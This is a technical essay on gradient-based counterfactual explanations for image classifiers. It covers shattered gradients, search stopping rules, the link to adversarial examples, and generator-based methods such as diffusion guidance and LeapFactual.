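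Each hidden unit adds one linear inequality to the description of a region. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST digits, so the region around a digit consists of all images that satisfy the same 3,072 inequalities. An image that violates just one of them has a different gradient.

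How much the new gradient differs from the old one depends on the network's depth and architecture, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied ReLU networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative behaved like a random walk. Each kink adds one random weight to it, so neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, with no correlation between neighbouring values.

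They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2^L in such a network with L layers. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from input to output, and a path contributes to the correlation only if all its units are on for both inputs. The proof assumes that half the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Half the units that are on for one input are therefore on for the other, so each layer halves the correlation. After 24 layers, the correlation is about one in 17 million. Two very similar inputs should share more active units than the proof assumes, so the formula probably overstates how much gradients change over tiny distances.

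ResNets, including the smile classifier, have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and preserve much more of the correlation. With batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, the correlation in a ResNet falls roughly as 1/√L instead of 1/2^L. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also scales down each layer's contribution to a tenth. When Balduzzi and colleagues computed gradients for CIFAR-10 photographs, the similarities between the gradients of different images faded quickly with depth in plain convolutional networks but were still visible in a 50-layer ResNet.

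These results all describe untrained networks, and the researchers expected shattering to decrease once training began. Some later papers omit this qualification. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), for example, cites shattered gradients as the reason heat maps from deep networks are noisy.

### What training changes

Gradients seem to change much less erratically in small networks trained on MNIST than in a random 24-layer network. Zhang and Wu found that the gradient in one linear region was closely related to the gradients in the surrounding regions, and that batch normalisation weakened this relation slightly. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) found relatively few regions within a small radius of an input, so the regions aren't necessarily tiny. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep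 Networks* (2019), the distance to the nearest region boundary stays roughly constant throughout training on MNIST, so any reduction in shattering there probably comes from smaller jumps in the gradient between regions rather than from fewer boundaries.

Gradients of larger trained networks are still often noisy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compared networks trained in different ways on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet. Ordinary training produced noisy, diffuse gradient maps. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, produced sparser maps that changed less when the researchers added noise to the input. This suggests that depth and ReLU units do not make noisy gradients unavoidable.

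Training also leaves some directions almost untouched. Suppose all the training images lie in a flat subspace, a simplified version of the data manifold. Each update then changes the first-layer weights by a combination of training images, so it can't alter the part of the weights perpendicular to that subspace. Unless something else acts on it, such as weight decay, that part keeps its random starting values. It doesn't affect the network's output for any image in the subspace, so the network can be perfectly accurate there. But it still contributes to the input gradient, which also covers changes that leave the subspace.

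*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) infers that if two networks are trained in the same way on the same kind of data, but from different random starting weights, the off-manifold parts of their gradients at the same input should be almost uncorrelated. The paper proves this for two-layer networks. The same line of theory gives a lower bound on the size of the off-manifold gradient, which suggests that an adversarial example is close by. This may be the clearest account of how an accurate classifier can have a nearly random gradient, although it assumes that the data lie in a flat subspace, which real data don't.

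### Kinks near the decision boundary

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) studied the decision boundary specifically in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, whereas the findings above concern gradients at any input. They estimated how densely the linear regions are packed around an input by placing a few points around it and counting the units that are on for some of the points and off for others. In a fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, this density began its final fall around the training digits after about 10,000 training steps. Two-dimensional slices through the input space showed many kinks gathering around the decision boundary. They conclude that late in training the network becomes smoother near the training examples and less smooth at the boundary.

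Many classifiers may never reach this state. The researchers kept training the networks long after training error was close to zero, in some cases for 100,000 steps or more, and they left batch normalisation out of the ResNet-18 because the effect doesn't appear with it.

Many kinks close together also don't necessarily make the gradient erratic. If they all turn the gradient the same way, they add up to a smooth bend, and the gradient zigzags only if the turns alternate in direction. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) measures the size of the gradient and the number of region changes along a path, but neither measures how far the gradient turns. The networks that Humayun and colleagues trained became harder to fool with adversarial examples as the kinks moved to the boundary, which would be surprising if the boundary had become as ragged as the one in the ripple example.

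Zhang and Wu measured the width of a region by the largest ball that fits inside it. They followed a straight line from each test digit towards the average image of another class, and found that the regions where the class changed were usually narrower than those around the test digits. But on the path to an adversarial example, the regions at the boundary were more like those around the digits. A search for the smallest change may therefore cross the boundary where the kinks are no denser than usual.

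### Fine detail in images

For images, "high-frequency" can also mean fine detail, such as hair or a checkerboard of single pixels. Such detail is different from rapid variation in the network's output. For example, the output could change smoothly as a checkerboard gains contrast but erratically as the whole image gets brighter. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the two often occur together, but their theorems concern only the output's variation.

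Gradient heat maps tend to be full of fine detail, and according to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it is uncertain whether this reflects features the network has learned or a limitation of the method. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) trace much of it to the way convolutional networks shrink an image. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient passes back only to the position that held this value, and the other positions get zero. Average-pooling spreads the gradient evenly over the window. Strided convolution, which moves a filter several pixels at a time, can also leave a pattern in the gradient. If a three-pixel-wide filter moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel falls under two filter positions and the rest under one.

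In ResNet-50, the fine detail in the gradient increased at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so the increase comes at least partly from the architecture rather than from training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced the fine detail.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the gradient's fine detail carries information. A gradient should predict how the output responds to a small change ε, through f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x). Removing the fine detail hardly increased the error of this prediction, while replacing the gradient with zeros, noise or a shuffled copy increased it more. Removing the detail also raised the plain gradient's score on a combined insertion and deletion test from 0.18 to 0.28, though another measure of fidelity stayed about the same (0.40 against 0.39). The improvement was smaller for a vision transformer, and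 they suggest that another factor may be involved there.

Their results concern gradients at ordinary photographs. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested whether fine detail matters for the position of the boundary. They split images into wave patterns from coarse to fine, then searched for the smallest change that flips the class using only patterns from one narrow band. For MNIST and ImageNet networks, the boundary was close along coarse patterns and far along fine ones. For CIFAR-10 networks, the distances were more even.

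These differences come mainly from the training data. When the researchers swapped the coarse and fine patterns in every MNIST or ImageNet image and trained new networks, the distances to the decision boundary along those patterns largely swapped too. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the fine patterns removed. Its boundary was far away along fine patterns, yet it lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy on the original photographs. A network trained on the originals classified just 27% of the filtered images correctly, so it must have relied on fine detail that the other network didn't need.

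Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images, especially along fine patterns. This happened on CIFAR-10 even though the training changed the images almost entirely along coarse patterns. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that small shifts in the training examples can reshape the boundary in directions perpendicular to the shift.

The two sets of results are reasonably consistent for ImageNet. The gradient of a convolutional network contains fine detail that comes from pooling and predicts little about the output, and an image has to move far along fine patterns alone to reach the decision boundary. A counterfactual search that follows the raw gradient can still add this detail to the image at every step. On CIFAR-10, however, fine detail in a counterfactual may accurately reflect what the network uses, even if no person could interpret it.

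## How a gradient search reaches the boundary and where it stops

A gradient search for a counterfactual is a short loop. Let L be a class loss such as cross-entropy, d a distance measure, c the weight of the distance penalty, and η the step size.

1. Set x′ to the original photograph x.
2. Compute the gradient of L(x′) + c · d(x, x′) with respect to x′.
3. Subtract η times this gradient from x′, and clip any pixel value that has left the allowed range.
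4. If x′ meets the stopping rule, return it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The stopping rule has a large effect on the result. Suppose the smile classifier gives a photograph a margin of 5, or 99.3% for "not smiling", and the margin falls by 1 for every unit of distance the search moves. The decision boundary is then at a distance of 5. Without a penalty, three common rules give very different pictures:

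- Stop at the flip. The search ends at the first step past 5. If it overshoots by 0.1, the classifier gives "smiling" 52%.
- Stop at a set confidence. A target of 90% takes the search to 7.2, and 99% takes it to 9.6, nearly twice as far as the boundary.
- Stop after a fixed number of steps. With the cross-entropy of the target class and a step size of 0.1, 20 steps get only to about 2, where "smiling" has 5%.

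Theobald and colleagues combined two of these rules, stopping at 99% or after 500 steps. A search that runs out of steps still returns an image, even if the class has not changed. When the researchers tried to turn a handwritten 5 into a 1 with an earlier method that alters only a few pixels, the classifiers gave the final image a probability of about 10⁻⁵ for "1".

### When the penalty stops the search first

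Adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared distance d opposes the search with a force of 0.1d, the penalty's derivative. The search stops where this force equals the pull of the class loss. For cross-entropy, that pull is the source-class probability, which is 0.5 on the boundary at d = 5. The penalty's force there is also 0.5, so the search stops exactly on the boundary. If the steps are small, the search approaches from the near side without crossing, so a rule that stops it when the predicted class flips never takes effect.

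Squared error does much worse. Its pull is only 0.013 at the start because the softmax is saturated, and the penalty's resistance balances it at about d = 0.15, where "smiling" still has a probability below 1%. The pull grows to about 0.3 near the boundary, but the resistance there is over 0.4.

This table gives the distance at which a search from the original photograph comes to rest for three penalty weights:

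| Penalty weight | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Hinge (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.15 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The weight affects the stopping point least with the hinge loss. For any weight below about 0.083, the search stops at d = 6, where the gradient of the hinge loss drops to zero.

### Changing the weight during the search

The right weight varies from photograph to photograph, so people adjust it as they go. With cross-entropy and a linear margin, the search stops on the boundary when the weight is ‖∇m‖²/(4m), where m is the initial margin. A photograph with the same margin but twice the gradient therefore needs four times the weight.

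Raising the weight on the class term, as Wachter and colleagues do, has the same effect as lowering the penalty. With squared error, this can make the stopping point jump suddenly. At a penalty weight of 0.0175, the search in the example stops at d = 0.9, but at 0.017 it continues to 5.45, where the classifier gives "smiling" 61%. The class term's pull is weakest relative to the penalty at a distance of about 1, and once the search passes that point, it continues until it has crossed the boundary. Raising the penalty weight to 0.025 then brings it back to 5.

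Between these weights, the result depends on where the search starts. At 0.02, a search from the original photograph stops at 0.6, while one that starts beyond the boundary settles at 5.3. This is a simple case of the local minima that led Wachter and colleagues to use random starting values. (Pawelczyk and colleagues restate the method with the weight on the distance term but still have it increase, which would hold the search back more tightly in each round. They presumably meant the reverse.)

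Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, find the weight for each image by binary search. Their class term is the reciprocal of the source-class cross-entropy. This removes the saturation at the start of the search, because the term's gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude of about 148 at a margin of 5 and about 1 on the boundary.

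Theobald and colleagues fixed the penalty weight at 0.001 because at higher values the search never reached the target class. Their penalty was the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so its gradient has the same size however far a pixel has moved. With cross-entropy and, for simplicity, two classes, a pixel that has moved keeps going only while the source-class probability times the margin's derivative for that pixel exceeds the weight. At 99% confidence in the target class, the source-class probability is 0.01, so the derivative must be above 0.1 for a weight of 0.001 and above 1 for a weight of 0.01. A high confidence target therefore practically requires a weak penalty, which does little to keep the change small.

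### Estimating the distance to the boundary

One can also estimate how far away the boundary is without searching, from the margin and its gradient at the original input:

distance ≈ |m(x)| / ‖∇m(x)‖

If the margin is linear, this formula gives the exact distance to the nearest point on the boundary, which lies straight along the gradient. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds an attack from this formula. The attack moves the image by the estimated distance, recomputes the margin and gradient there, and repeats until the class changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class and moves toward the nearest one. Because the steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it, the attack lengthens the total change by 2% at the end. It isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. The average change it found had 0.19% of the Euclidean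 length of the image for GoogLeNet, and 11% and 20% for two MNIST networks.

On a curved margin, the estimate can be too long or too short. Compare two margins:

m₁(d) = 5 − d + 0.02d²

m₂(d) = 5 − d − 0.02d²

m₁ and m₂ both start at 5 with a slope of −1, so the estimate is 5 for both. m₁ flattens out and reaches zero at 5.64, while m₂ gets steeper and reaches zero at 4.58. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) makes the same point about the loss, where more curvature brings the flip closer for the same value and gradient.

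Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, studies whether a single step of the estimated length takes someone whom a classifier has rejected to the boundary. For short steps, the step reaches the boundary if the margin steepens along the way and falls short if the margin flattens. Any rule that uses only the margin and the gradient at the start must either leave one of the two people above rejected or require more change than necessary from the other. In tests with small networks, the step reached the boundary for about 74% of rejected people in COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants, and for all rejected people in a German credit dataset. Yueksel recommends checking the classifier at points along the line wherever practical, which makes the estimate unnecessary.

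The estimate also depends on the choice of score. The source-class probability minus 0.5 is zero on the same boundary as the margin, but at a margin of 5 it gives a distance of 74 instead of 5, because the probability is saturated and its gradient is very small. Yueksel could move the step's success rate from 0 to 100% on three datasets by rescaling the score without changing any decision.

Ripples mislead a gradient search more than smooth curvature does. In the earlier example, m(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x), an input near x = 0.5 is about 0.5 from the boundary. Where the slope there is 6, the estimated distance is only 0.08. Half a ripple further on, the slope is −4, and the gradient leads the search away from the boundary.

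The linear estimate of distance seems reliable for the last small step to the boundary, but much less so for a confidently classified input. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that it significantly underestimates the distance except for inputs within 0.01 of the boundary. Following the gradient's direction until the class changed gave a much better figure. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) found the estimate typically accurate for ReLU networks, and more accurate for wide ones. However, its test inputs lay between the boundaries of two similar networks, so they were probably close to both.

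### Why the nearest flip is usually adversarial

Euclidean distance, the standard measure of distance between images, is much smaller for a faint change to the whole image than for a clear change to one part. In the earlier example of a photograph with 30,000 values, shifting each by 0.01 was enough to reach the boundary. The length of that change is √(30,000 × 0.01²), or 1.7. Redrawing the mouth might change 500 values by 0.5 each, which has a length of 11.2, so a search for the smallest change will find the faint pattern instead.

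Summing the absolute changes instead reverses the order, giving 300 for the pattern and 250 for the mouth. But the search then concentrates on the pixels with the largest derivatives, which may not be in the mouth.

The other half of the explanation is that the gradient points mostly off the data manifold. As the previous section described, training does little to control the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. If the margin is linear with value 5, and its gradient has a component of length 1 along the manifold and one of length 10 perpendicular to it, the nearest flip is 5/√101, or about 0.5 away, and 99% of its squared length lies off the manifold. The nearest flip that stays on the manifold is 5 away. An unconstrained search will therefore make little use of how the classifier responds to changes in real faces, even if that response is sensible.

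Adversarial flips exist in many directions. Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and found the closest flip for each, then the closest in a direction perpendicular to the first, then perpendicular to both, and so on. The distance grew slowly and smoothly. For an ordinary network, the changes became noticeable only after about 50 directions, so each photograph had about 50 independent ways of changing class that people would miss. For an adversarially trained network, the changes became noticeable after about 20.

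They also measured the boundary's curvature and found it was higher between a photograph and its adversarial version than between two photographs of different classes. Adversarial training reduced the curvature in both places. So a search for the smallest change tends to end where the boundary is more curved than it is between real images of different classes.

Researchers disagree on why such flips exist, and Freiesleben reviews four explanations. The first is that adversarial examples lie in small, improbable regions that neither training nor test data reach. The second is that many networks are nearly linear, and the third is that the decision boundary is tilted so that it passes close to the data. The fourth, by Ilyas and colleagues, is that the network uses features that predict the class but that people don't use. If this is right, an adversarial change may accurately reflect what the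 network has learned, even if nobody can interpret it.

This problem also affects classifiers other than ordinary neural networks. Shao and Kersting ran Wachter and colleagues' search on a classifier that models how probable each image is within each class, and the resulting digits were still wiggly and noisy.

### What went wrong on handwritten digits

Theobald and colleagues could not reliably produce counterfactuals by searching over pixels, even on MNIST, one of the easiest image classification tasks. They trained a digit classifier adversarially, which usually improves counterfactuals, but many of their dozens of attempts failed. One attempt to turn a 5 into a 1 produced a noisy image that resembled no digit.

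They then tried REVISE, which uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and decodes the code back into an image. REVISE changes the code and passes the decoded image to the classifier. This removed much of the noise, but one search ended at an arbitrary symbol that the classifier classified as a 1 with at least 99% confidence. Averaging the loss over 50 classifiers made little difference.

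They trace the problem first to the empty regions of pixel space between the digits, where a classifier can put its boundary anywhere, with the steep transition and plateaus described earlier. The VAE makes this worse by devoting most of its latent space to realistic images and squeezing the empty regions into thin layers. In latent space, an unrealistic image on the other side of the boundary can therefore be very close to a realistic one. As soon as the search enters the transition, the target probability jumps to nearly 1, and the search stops before the image has become a convincing digit. This would explain why waiting for a probability of 99% doesn't guarantee a convincing digit. In some searches the probability also rose and fell along the way, and in one search from 3 to 8 the ensemble version of REVISE was stuck at a local maximum for more than 200 steps.

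Clarity replaces the image classifier with an ensemble of small classifiers trained on the latent codes. The search minimises their average cross-entropy plus a penalty on the change in the code. The target probability now rises gradually between two digits, and the gradient is up to ten times faster to compute because it doesn't pass through the decoder. A single latent-code classifier turned a 6 into a very realistic 3 but left artefacts when turning a 5 into a 1, while the ensemble produced a convincing 1.

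The evidence for Clarity is thin. Theobald and colleagues judged the digits by eye and printed only a few comparisons. They call their results on CelebA, where the task was to change hair colour, preliminary. Clarity and REVISE did similarly well there, though REVISE sometimes altered the person's face or added makeup. Accuracy on MNIST fell from about 99% to 96%. Clarity also stops based on the probability for the latent code, then returns the decoded image without re-encoding it to check its class.

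Clarity also cannot explain an existing classifier, as its developers acknowledge, because it replaces that classifier with one that is easier to search. If the original network classifies an arbitrary symbol as a 1, a user can learn this from REVISE's failure but not from Clarity's success.

### Do explanations and attacks find the same points?

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared three gradient methods on a locally linear score, f(x) = w · x + b, with the boundary at zero. They are Wachter and colleagues' search, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The changes that these make to the input are

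- Wachter and colleagues: δ = −f(x) w / (λ + ‖w‖²)
- DeepFool: δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²
- Carlini and Wagner: δ = c w

where λ is the weight of the distance penalty and c the weight of the attack's class loss. All three move the input along w and differ only in how far. The bounds on the distance between their results follow from this, and they get tighter as the input gets closer to the boundary.

The formula above shows that the counterfactual search stops short of the boundary for every positive λ. With f(x) = −5, ‖w‖ = 1 and λ = 0.05, it moves 4.76 instead of the 5 needed to reach the boundary. The first two methods therefore coincide only in the limit as λ goes to zero. The paper claims that they coincide exactly at a particular positive value of λ, but its derivation in the appendix omits a factor of 1/λ. This error doesn't affect the main result, because the direction is the same for every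 λ.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran their experiments on logistic regression and small neural networks, using a German credit dataset, a census income dataset and COMPAS. They ranked the features by how much each method changed them and correlated the rankings. For the neural networks on COMPAS and the income data, Wachter and colleagues' search correlated strongly with the two gradient attacks (0.92 to 0.97) and less with an attack that searches a generative model's latent space (0.71 and 0.74). C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that also searches the latent space, correlated almost perfectly with that attack (0.98 to 1.00) and only moderately with the gradient attacks (0.63 to 0.70).

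So the result of a search seems to depend much more on the space it moves through than on whether it was designed to explain or to deceive. However, some of the agreement comes from the setup, because the gradient methods have only one direction to follow in a linear model and the two latent-space methods shared a decoder. The networks were also tiny, with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units. Nobody asked people whether the changes made sense, so the high correlations are as consistent with attacks that produce reasonable advice as with explanations that exploit flaws.

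*Counterfactual Training* (2026) generates counterfactuals while training a network and reuses those with small enough changes as adversarial examples, so adversarial training takes almost no extra computation. It therefore distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by the size of the change, whereas Freiesleben distinguishes them by whether the new label is wrong.

### A true statement about the model

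Suppose the search returns a photograph with a faint pattern over it, and the classifier labels it "smiling". One can defend this as an explanation because the statement "if the pixels had these values, the network would output 'smiling'" is true, and anyone with access to the network can check it. Wachter and colleagues similarly hold that counterfactuals in general describe what the system believes, which needn't match reality, and that one can state them without knowing what causes what.

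If the closest counterfactual for a law student changes the student's race, that one counterfactual shows that the model's prediction for the student depends on race. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways in which the prediction depends on the data.

People want to know what the model generally responds to, and a change that flips its prediction for one input doesn't tell them. There may be 50 other changes, in perpendicular directions, that also flip the prediction and give equally true counterfactuals. The pattern that flips the prediction for one photograph may do nothing to the next, whose gradient is different. Wachter and colleagues themselves wrote that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as for it to be close to the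 original input. Browne and Swift argue that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what their hidden layers represent.

The statement may not even hold a little further along the same path. In the ripple example, a search that starts at x = 0.5 and follows the overall slope until the class flips stops just below x = 0.0098. A person who took this as advice to lower x, and lowered it to 0.005 to be safe, would be back in the original class. If the search had continued until the classifier gave the target class 60% confidence, it would have stopped at about x = −0.4, well clear of the ripple.

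## Keeping the search among realistic inputs

Most of a classifier's gradient points away from realistic images, so an unrestricted search moves toward unrealistic ones. One remedy is to search over the inputs of a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, and give the classifier the resulting images. REVISE does this with an autoencoder, and later methods use more powerful generators in much the same way.

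### How a generator filters the gradient

Let g be a generator that turns a latent code z into an image x = g(z). Its Jacobian J is the table of derivatives ∂x_i/∂z_j, so a small change Δz in the code changes the image by J Δz. By the chain rule, the gradient of the margin with respect to the code is

∇_z m(g(z)) = Jᵀ ∇m

A step of size λ down this gradient changes the image by approximately

Δx ≈ −λ J Jᵀ ∇m

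A search over pixels would change the image by −λ ∇m. If a faint pattern n is perpendicular to every column of J, no small change of the code can produce it. In that case Jᵀ n = 0, so the part of ∇m along n contributes nothing to the gradient with respect to the code, Jᵀ ∇m, however large that part is.

Many generators can produce unrealistic patterns, but only weakly. In the earlier example, the gradient had a component of length 1 along the data manifold and one of length 10 perpendicular to it. Suppose a unit step in latent space moves the image by 1 along the manifold but only 0.01 perpendicular to it. J Jᵀ then multiplies the two components by 1 and 0.0001, leaving 1 and 0.001. The perpendicular component's share of the squared length falls from 99% to about a millionth.

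### Normalising flows

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues prove in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (2024) that this shrinkage occurs when the generator is a well-trained normalising flow. A flow is a network that can be run backwards exactly, with as many latent numbers as the image has pixel values. Their method, usually called DiffeoCF, runs the flow backwards to get the photograph's code, then follows the gradient of the target-class probability with respect to that code. DiffeoCF returns the decoded image once the classifier reaches a set confidence, or nothing if the search runs out of steps first.

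A flow is invertible, so it doesn't remove any direction completely. But a flow trained on realistic images shrinks movement in directions that lead away from them, and the thinner the layer of realistic images, the more it shrinks that movement. The method also has a version for generators with only an approximate inverse, which can lose some information about the photograph but works better with large images.

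The tests included a CelebA classifier for blond hair. Simple classifiers tended to give counterfactuals the same new label as the tested classifier did, but not adversarial examples. The training images nearest to a counterfactual were mostly of the target class. Adversarial examples were further from the training images than the original photographs were when distance was measured in the flow's latent space, but not when it was measured in pixels. The latent-space comparison is somewhat circular, because the flow used to measure distance also kept the counterfactuals close to the data.

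The guarantee depends on how well the flow models the data. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) trained a flow on data with a hole in the middle, which the flow represented poorly. Plain gradient steps in a VAE's latent space also strayed from the data. The paper proposes measuring distance in latent space so that paths through sparse regions count as longer.

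Shao and Kersting had already avoided both kinds of generator, noting that such models consistently fail certain tests of recognising images from outside the training data. Their method takes two gradient steps, and the second uses a sum-product network, which computes the probability of an image exactly. The second step ignores the classifier, so it can flip the class back, although they report a high success rate.

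### Denoising before classifying

Most visual counterfactual methods since 2022 use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Its training examples are mixtures

x_a = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and a runs from 1 (the clean photograph) down to 0 (pure noise). The network estimates ε, and one generates an image by removing a little of the estimated noise at a time. For a counterfactual, one can add some noise to the original photograph and let the classifier's gradient steer its removal. Most classifiers have never seen noisy images in training, so the gradient has to come from a denoised version.

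DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, gets this version the slow way. At every step it runs a complete inner round of denoising, computes the classifier's gradient on the clean result, and uses it to adjust the noisy image. The next denoising step then pulls the adjusted image back towards realistic ones. FastDiME (2024) replaces the inner round with a single estimate,

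x̂ = (x_a − √(1 − a) · ε̂) / √a

where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. According to Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, this makes the method about 20 times faster. Its cost grows in proportion to the number of diffusion steps, while DiME's grows with the square.

With ACE, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, went back to searching over pixels, but put a denoiser F in front of the classifier:

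minimise L(F(x′)) + λ d(x′, x)

Here L is the classifier's loss for the target class. F adds a little noise to the image and then removes it. If this erases some faint pattern n, adding n to the image makes no difference to the classifier's input, so the gradient along n is zero. An ordinary adversarial attack can then carry out the search. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of computation, so the CelebA experiments used only 5 steps of a 50-step diffusion model.

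Denoising can also change features unrelated to the class, such as the hairstyle in a search for a smile. ACE therefore ends by marking the regions that changed most, restoring the original everywhere else, and blending the two with the diffusion model. Bender and colleagues instead do this at every step of the search, because restoring the original at the end can spoil other desirable properties of the counterfactual.

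### Borrowing the gradient of a robust classifier

In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) found that denoising was not enough when they worked with ImageNet classifiers. They started halfway through a 200-step diffusion process and computed the gradient through the one-step estimate. They also rescaled the gradients of the class and distance terms to fixed lengths so that a saturated softmax could not upset their balance. The process still made hardly any visible change when an ordinary classifier guided it, but it drew convincing features of the target class when the classifier was adversarially trained.

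Their solution, cone projection, combines the two. Let v be the gradient of the classifier they want to explain and w the gradient of the robust one. If the angle between v and w is at most α, the search follows w. If it is larger, the search follows the direction nearest to w that is still within α of v:

u = cos(α) · v/‖v‖ + sin(α) · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. The projected gradient is (u · w) u. Augustin and his co-authors state that following it always raises the explained classifier's target probability, provided α is below 90°. This isn't quite right, because u · w becomes negative when v and w are more than 90° + α apart, and the search then moves against v. Such strong disagreement is probably rare in spaces with so many dimensions, where two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular.

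If the gradients are perpendicular and the cone is 30°, the explained classifier contributes three quarters of the step's squared length and the robust one contributes a quarter. But the explained classifier's share is mostly noise, which the diffusion model tends to remove, so the visible changes may come largely from the robust classifier.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested cone projection on a random classifier, whose gradients towards the target class are meaningless. The method still produced meaningful changes, which could only have come from the robust model. We learn little about a classifier from an explanation that looks as good when the classifier is random as when it is trained.

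The choice of gradient also matters for medical images. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), guiding the diffusion model with an ordinary classifier's gradients added hardly noticeable lesions to healthy retinas, while cone projection added realistic ones. Turning diseased retinas into healthy ones worked even with the ordinary classifier, possibly because a diffusion model can remove a lesion with little guidance but needs a good gradient to draw one.

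### What filtering does not solve

A generator removes only the part of the gradient that points away from realistic images, so the classifier's quirks among realistic images remain. Suppose the x in the ripple example measures how far the corners of the mouth turn up. Every value of x then gives a realistic face, so the generator does not remove the ripple. Bender and colleagues point out that DiffeoCF, DiME, ACE and FastDiME lack a mechanism against such variation. They instead search on a smoothed surrogate.

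Filtering the gradient through a generator can also remove features that the classifier uses. If none of the generator's training images had a copyright tag in the corner, it probably can't produce one, and the tag's contribution to the gradient is removed along with the noise. A classifier that relies entirely on the tag would then appear to depend on something else, or the search would find no change that alters its decision.

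The gradient can vanish in the generator as well as in the softmax. The search follows Jᵀ ∇m, which is small whenever J is small, even if the classifier responds strongly. When Cao and colleagues ran a gradient search through a VAE with ordinary ReLU units, the images did not change at all. They had to switch to leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of a negative input instead of zero, and set the weight of the distance penalty to just 0.0006.

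### LeapFactual

Cao and colleagues also object that gradient searches stop just past the classifier's learned boundary, which may differ from the true boundary between the classes. A digit changed just enough for the classifier to label it a 6 may lack the features of a real 6, even if its strokes are realistic.

Alternatively, a conditional generator takes the class as a separate input, so one can change the class and keep the rest of the latent code. This method needs no gradient, but the result may lie far from any boundary, and each new classifier needs a new generator. LeapFactual, which Cao and colleagues published in October 2025, keeps an existing generator and trains a smaller network to change the class within that generator's latent space.

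That network learns by flow matching. Let z₁ be the latent code of a training image, c the class that the classifier predicts for it, and z₀ a random draw from a Gaussian distribution. At time τ, a point moving in a straight line from z₀ to z₁ is at (1 − τ) z₀ + τ z₁, and its velocity is z₁ − z₀. The network v estimates this velocity from the point's position, the time and the class:

minimise E ‖v(τ, z, c) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

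Many lines pass near any given point, so the network learns their average velocity. Following these velocities from τ = 0 to τ = 1 turns noise into a code typical of class c, and following them backwards turns such a code into noise. A counterfactual comes from repeated "leaps", each with two parts:

- Lifting: start from the current code, and follow the velocities for the currently predicted class backwards to τ = 0. This removes the class information.
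- Landing: follow the velocities for the target class forwards to τ = 1. This adds the information of the new class.

Both parts multiply the velocity by a step size γ. With γ = 1, a leap replaces the class completely, and with a smaller γ it blends the two classes. After each leap, the classifier labels the decoded image, and the next lifting uses that label. In a task with many classes, the image may pass through a third class on the way to the target class.

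A simple case has an exact solution. Suppose the code is a single number, and the codes of "not smiling" and "smiling" faces form bell curves around −2 and 2, each as wide as the noise distribution. The flow for a class then adds the centre of that class to the noise. In a full leap from −1.7, lifting subtracts −2, which gives 0.3, and landing adds 2, which gives 2.3. With γ = 0.1, a leap moves the code by only about 0.32. A face that starts at −2 crosses a boundary at 0 on the seventh leap and ends at 0.25. The current and target classes are then the same, so lifting and landing cancel and the code stops moving. Blending alone therefore stops just past the learned boundary, as a gradient search does.

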